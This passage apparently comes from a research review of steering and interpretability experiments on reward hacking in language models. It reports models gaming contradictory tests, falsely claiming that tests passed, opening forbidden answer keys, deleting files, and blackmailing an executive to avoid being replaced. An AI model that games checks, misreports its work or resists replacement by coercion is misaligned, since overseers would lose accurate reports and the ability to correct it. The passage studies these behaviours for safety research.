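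Subtracting twice as much eliminated the cheating, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model kept reporting that the tests had passed, even just after receiving a message that they had failed. The direction also worked differently as a detector in GPT-OSS-20B, where readings were high in honest failures as well as hacks.

### Evidence about a shared deception feature

Wu and Tang's results give some reason to doubt that reward hacking always depends on a general representation of deceit. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar with retrained probes. After reinforcement learning, a probe for the task's own domain still separated hacked code from honest code, while probes for general deception did much worse.

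Deception could still play a causal part in hacking despite the weak correlation. Wu and Tang projected out and penalized only the shortcut direction, so they did not test whether hacking depends on deception. Training could also lead a model to stop representing its hacks as deceptive, which would keep the measured deception score low while the hacking continued.

The model and the type of hack may also matter. A model with 3 or 4 billion parameters can learn that a certain print statement earns points without representing the grader as someone to fool. Larger models that reason at length may represent it that way. Meek and colleagues found a hacking direction in Qwen3.5-27B, and the words the J-lens associates with it include "trick" and "disguise". Steering GPT-4o toward the deception latent made it more deceptive, but the effect on hacking is unknown.

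A shortcut feature could cause both reward hacking and wider misbehavior. A model takes a shortcut when it removes a safety check to make a system faster, or when it invents a web search result instead of admitting that it has no search tool. Wu and Tang did not measure such behavior, so their results do not show whether the shortcut direction affects anything beyond hacking.

Beigi and colleagues measured wider misbehavior with Betley's general questions, but compared it with what the model said about hacks instead of with its activations. For a fixed set of hacks, they counted how often a checkpoint's replies showed that it could judge the solution, predict that the tests would accept it and explain the exploit. Across checkpoints, this score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers. Both rose during training, which can produce a strong correlation without a causal link.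 The score rose about 45 steps before misaligned answers did, but two effects of the same training can appear at different times.

Another of their experiments offers a way to separate hacking from the model's understanding of how to exploit the grader. When they switched a hacking model to an accurate grader, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the score stayed at about 0.73. If misaligned answers also became rare after the switch, wider misbehavior would be following the hacking and not that understanding.

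## Steering one feature and measuring several behaviors

Wu and Tang measured only hacking when they changed a feature, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured only other misbehavior. The most direct test of a shared cause is to change one feature in one model and measure the rates of both hacking and another kind of misbehavior. The weights and prompts stay the same, so a change in either rate comes from the intervention.

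Adding the "provocative" latent caused two kinds of misbehavior, but neither was reward hacking. Two 2026 studies, one at Anthropic and one by Meek and colleagues, did include reward hacking.

### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

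v_desperate = (average over "desperate" stories) − (average over all 171 emotions)

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction. The researchers also projected out the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

One test varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, to check that the directions follow meaning as well as wording. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

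The hacking test used programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it used a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists. The resulting function passed the tests but did not work on lists in general. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

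The blackmail test used scenarios like the one in Gurnee and colleagues' study of test-awareness. Claude played an email assistant that is about to be replaced and knows about an executive's affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% and the rate of hacking from 5% to 70%. Steering toward "calm" made both less common. Changes this large are strong evidence that the "desperate" direction can affect both behaviors, but the sizes of the two increases can be compared only if the steering strengths were the same.

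The blackmail and hacking tests may have used different versions of the model. Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released model rarely blackmails anyone. It does not say which snapshot it used for the hacking test. If the snapshots differed, the results would still show that the direction has similar effects in two closely related models, but not that hacking and blackmail both depend on it in the same model.

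Other emotions had less regular effects. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail. Steering moderately toward "anger" also increased it, but steering strongly led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A study that tests only one strength could therefore miss an effect or get its sign wrong.

The results for blackmail may also depend on the model. *Gemotions*, a small replication in Gemma4-31B, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering, 89% after adding "desperate" and 82% after adding "calm". Both shifts were in the expected direction but small, and the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

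### Emotion, pressure or a dead end

Both of Anthropic's tests put the model in a situation with no acceptable way to succeed. The "desperate" direction may therefore represent the situation instead of an emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that people use the language of desperation to describe narrowing options, so a direction built from desperate stories would partly capture that situation. On this account, the reading falls after a successful hack because the model is no longer stuck.

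Peiris points out that steering toward "desperate" sometimes produced cheating with calm, methodical reasoning. She takes this as evidence against emotion as the cause, but a feature could affect what a model decides without affecting its tone. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Since both interventions increased cheating but had different effects on style, an agitated style alone probably did not cause the cheating.

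The way the directions were built does not show what they represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with averaged word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. These vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the other 11 with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics, even though the stories could not name the emotion. Vocabulary alone can therefore explain much of the success in recognizing emotions. But the experiment tested only recognition, so it does not explain why adding a direction to Claude changes how often it hacks.

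Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared emotion with other descriptions of the same predicament. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and subtracted several directions from its activations, each at a quarter of the activations' length. One was their direction for tasks going badly, which they call task badness.

| Direction subtracted | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
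| None, or a random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction lowered cheating by 14 percentage points, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. Nostalgia has no obvious connection with contradictory tests, so a comparison with random directions can make an emotion look more specifically involved than it is. Desperation had a larger effect than nostalgia, but task badness had the largest effect of the three.

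The researchers then split task badness into the part that 53 emotion directions can account for and the remainder. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder at equal strength cut it to 70%. The emotional part is a blend of desperation, shame, frustration and similar emotions. A direction that represented only a lack of options would fit Peiris's account better, although a blend of negative emotions might describe the situation better than any single emotion.

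Subtracting task badness also made Qwen keep submitting honest fixes for longer, and adding it made Qwen abandon them sooner. A direction could therefore reduce many kinds of misbehavior by making the model more persistent, without representing deceit or any other kind of wrongdoing.

Steering with the task badness direction did not affect every kind of cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, adding it raised cheating on contradictory tests from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to as little as 20%. In another task, the model played a contractor whose client kept rejecting its submissions, and it could copy a competitor's work. Neither task badness nor desperation changed how often it copied. The instructions left it unclear whether copying was allowed, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the directions affect only cheating that the model recognizes as forbidden. That is plausible,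 but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Natural pressure and steered pressure

Strong steering can show what a feature can do without showing that it matters at its usual strength. In the Qwen experiment, task badness naturally rose before a hack by about a tenth of the amount the researchers added or subtracted. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that the direction probably accounts for only part of the hacking that occurs without steering.

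Jhaveri and colleagues tested how Gemma 3 27B responds to natural pressure by rejecting its answers up to seven times in a row. They then gave it a chance to open a forbidden answer key, claim success on an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Opening the answer key became 38 percentage points more common and accounted for almost all of the increase.

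Readings for frustration and desperation, taken just before each opportunity, helped predict misbehavior even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections. But when they steered toward desperation without rejections, misbehavior fell by 4.0 points, about the same as the 4.2-point fall from a random direction. The steering was weak, so this result is only slight evidence against a causal role for the desperation direction. Rejection may have increased cheating through that direction or through something that accompanies it.

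Calm is unlikely to reduce misbehavior in general, given results from another Claude model. The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes steering an earlier version of that model in situations where it might delete files without permission or overwrite another developer's work. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward "frustration" or "paranoia" made them less common. The positive emotions reduced the deliberation that often leads the model to notice a risk.

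This result does not contradict the Sonnet 4.5 study, because the models, tasks and exact directions all differ. It suggests that a pleasant emotional state can make desperate workarounds less likely but hasty actions more likely. A researcher who measured only hacking and blackmail would conclude that calm makes a model safer, and might deploy an intervention that increases careless damage.

### A direction from hacking and declining

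Meek and colleagues built their direction from the model's own decisions about whether to cheat. They collected 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning and actions on programming tasks with contradictory tests, and Qwen hacked in 42 of them. A judge model labeled the sentences in which Qwen moved toward a hack and the ones in which it declined one, for example by accepting that an honest program would fail.

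The researchers fitted the direction on 24 of the 42 hacking transcripts. They took their separate directions for hacking, v_h, and for declining, v_d, scaled each to length 1, and subtracted one from the other:

u = (v_h − v_d) / ‖v_h − v_d‖

Because v_h and v_d both have length 1, (v_h − v_d)·(v_h + v_d) = 1 − 1 = 0. The part that hacking and declining share lies along v_h + v_d, so it contributes nothing to u. Both kinds of sentence tend to come shortly before the model acts, and excluding the shared part removes much of the problem this creates.

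The team tried two ways of reducing hacking with u. One was to subtract the same amount from every token of the model's reasoning. The other was activation capping, which lowers the reading along u only when it exceeds a threshold τ:

h → h − max(0, h·u − τ)u

For example, h = (2, 6) and u = (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 6. With τ = 3, the excess is 3, so the activations become (2, 6) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 3.6), with a reading of 3. A token with a reading of 1 would not change. Setting τ below zero pushes even neutral tokens toward declining.

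The evaluation used 30 programming tasks, each in its original, solvable version and in a version with contradictory tests. Qwen attempted each version twice, so every percentage below comes from 60 attempts.

| Change along u | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
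| Subtract 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtract 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Subtract 8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Hacking almost disappeared, and the changes in the last column are small enough to be chance, so the intervention did not work by making Qwen generally incapable of programming. But the results include no comparison with steering along a random or unrelated direction, and the nostalgia result in another Qwen model shows why the unrelated one would be useful.

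Very different interventions suppressed hacking equally well. Instructions to behave honestly cut hacking to 2%, although adding one sentence telling the model to disregard them undid most of the improvement. The researchers also trained a direction to make refusals to hack more likely. Adding enough of it eliminated hacking and left the solve rate at 82%, but the words that the J-lens associates with this direction have no clear meaning. Suppressing hacking by steering a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction normally produces it.

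The direction u also reduced hacking outside programming. On non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, subtracting u at a strength of 24, chosen on separate prompts from the same dataset, lowered hacking from 42% to 28% and nonsensical answers from 4% to 1%. That strength was several times what the programming tasks needed and removed only a third of the hacks, so u seems to transfer only partly. These prompts measure only reward hacking, so the result doesn't show whether u affects other misbehavior.

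### Lies told by characters in stories

To test another behavior, Meek and colleagues asked Qwen to write short stories while they added or subtracted u. In each story, someone asks the main character a direct question, and answering honestly would leave the character worse off. In one, a man returns a stereo that broke after its warranty ended. He gets a free replacement if he says the damage happened in the mail, but a $400 repair bill if he tells the truth. A judge model recorded whether the character lied, evaded the question or told the truth.

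Qwen wrote each of six stories 20 times at every steering strength. The first column of rates below shows the average across all six, which gives 120 stories per row.

| Amount of u added | Lies, all stories | Lies, stereo | Lies, résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 27% | 25% | 90% |
| −8 | 29% | 45% | 70% |
| 0 | 33% | 45% | 70% |
| +8 | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| +16 | 56% | 90% | 80% |

Adding 16 increased the number of stories with a lie from 40 to 67 out of 120, which is very unlikely to be due to chance if the stories are independent. Subtracting 16 reduced it only to 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the story about a job applicant with an exaggerated résumé, subtracting 16 raised the number of lies from 14 to 18 out of 20.

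This is the most relevant test of the hacking direction, because the direction came from programming transcripts but changed behavior that involves neither code nor a grader. By the standard for causal claims, adding u is enough to make characters lie more often, but u does not seem necessary for them to lie. Subtracting u at strength 4 cut hacking from 27% to 2% but lying only from 33% to 28%. If both depended on u to the same degree, lying should have fallen much more.

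The comparison is imperfect because the team steered the model's written reasoning in the programming tasks, whereas the stories came from Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers also note that the low starting rate of lies may have limited the decrease. That could matter for the story about a daughter who asks whether her father saw her in a play, where only 15% of characters lied without steering, but it can't explain the result for the résumé story, which started at 70%.

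Most characters who lied before steering may have done so because the plot called for it. For example, an applicant who has already exaggerated her résumé is likely to defend the exaggeration, regardless of the activation along u. Adding u could give characters a new reason to lie even if u did not contribute to the original lies.

Qwen was also writing stories at the user's request, so a character's lie does not mean that Qwen was deceiving the user. The J-lens associates u with words such as "cunning" and "sinister", so adding u may only have made the characters more devious. The stories could have become darker in other ways that the judge did not record.

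The distinction may matter less for language models than for human authors if the models use the same features for their own conduct and for fictional characters. Some evidence suggests they do. In Claude, the "desperate" direction was active both when the model read an executive's desperate emails and when it weighed blackmail on its own behalf. But a model could use the same feature for a character and for itself without being disposed to act like the character. A better experiment would be to steer Qwen toward hacking during a programming task and then ask it whether its program passed the tests. Researchers could check the answer against the test results, and a false answer would be the model's own lie.

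### Other reasons for two behaviors to move together

Pressure is the main alternative explanation in the Sonnet 4.5 study, since blackmail and hacking are both ways to avoid failure when honest conduct would lead to it. A direction that makes failure matter more to the model would increase both. That would be a shared cause, but a narrower one than a general willingness to deceive. It should have less effect on misbehavior that doesn't help the model avoid failure, such as gratuitously harmful advice.

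*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) tested whether steering along a distress-related direction makes models choose to harm the user. The larger models almost never did so without steering, but often did when steered toward "pain", even when they gained nothing from it. Steering along fear or random directions of equal size had much weaker effects, and one 32B model's factual accuracy stayed at about 69%. These controls make it unlikely that the direction merely damaged the model. They also suggest that some negative states weaken a model's avoidance of harm instead of pushing it to escape. The experiment did not include reward hacking, so it is unknown whether steering toward "pain" would increase that too.

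Meek's direction, u, may partly reflect whether Qwen is still trying to finish the task, which is a more serious concern here than for the emotion directions. When Qwen writes a sentence declining to hack, it is often about to give up and submit, so subtracting u may partly work by ending the attempt early. Meek and colleagues built a separate direction for approaching the next action, and its cosine similarity with u was −0.24. Removing that component from u would leave about 94% of its squared length (1 − 0.24²). They interpreted the corrected direction but report no steering with it. If subtracting the corrected direction reduced hacking just as well, early submission would not be the explanation. In any case, early submission cannot explain the extra lies in the stories, where there was nothing to submit.

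A direction may also change what the model assumes about its situation. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction for Qwen3.6-27B, built from pairs of prompts, one promising automatic grading and the other human grading. Steering toward automatic grading changed reward hacking, falsehoods, violent actions and scores for a Machiavellian personality, and steering toward human grading had the opposite effect. The researchers are unsure how to interpret these results. The direction is a particularly interesting candidate for a shared cause because training with an exploitable automatic grader might well strengthen the same feature.

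Steering results of this kind cannot show that learning to hack causes wider misbehavior through a feature. Anthropic and Meek's team each steered models that already hacked sometimes, and neither compared a hacking-trained model with a control. Showing this would require both models, and replacing the hacking-trained model's readings for "desperate" or for u with the control's.

The swap could still miss an important effect. Hacking relieves the pressure of a failing task, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that rewarding it could make pressure more likely to lead to cheating. Training might leave the pressure reading unchanged but make later layers more likely to respond to it with a hack. The hacking-trained model and the control would then have identical readings, so swapping them would have no effect.

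To detect this, researchers could add the same amount of the direction to both models and compare the increases. If hacking rose by 10 percentage points in the control and by 40 in the hacking-trained model, training would have made hacking more sensitive to the feature. A similar difference for sabotage would suggest that the sensitivity had spread. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, which gives some reason to expect such changes.
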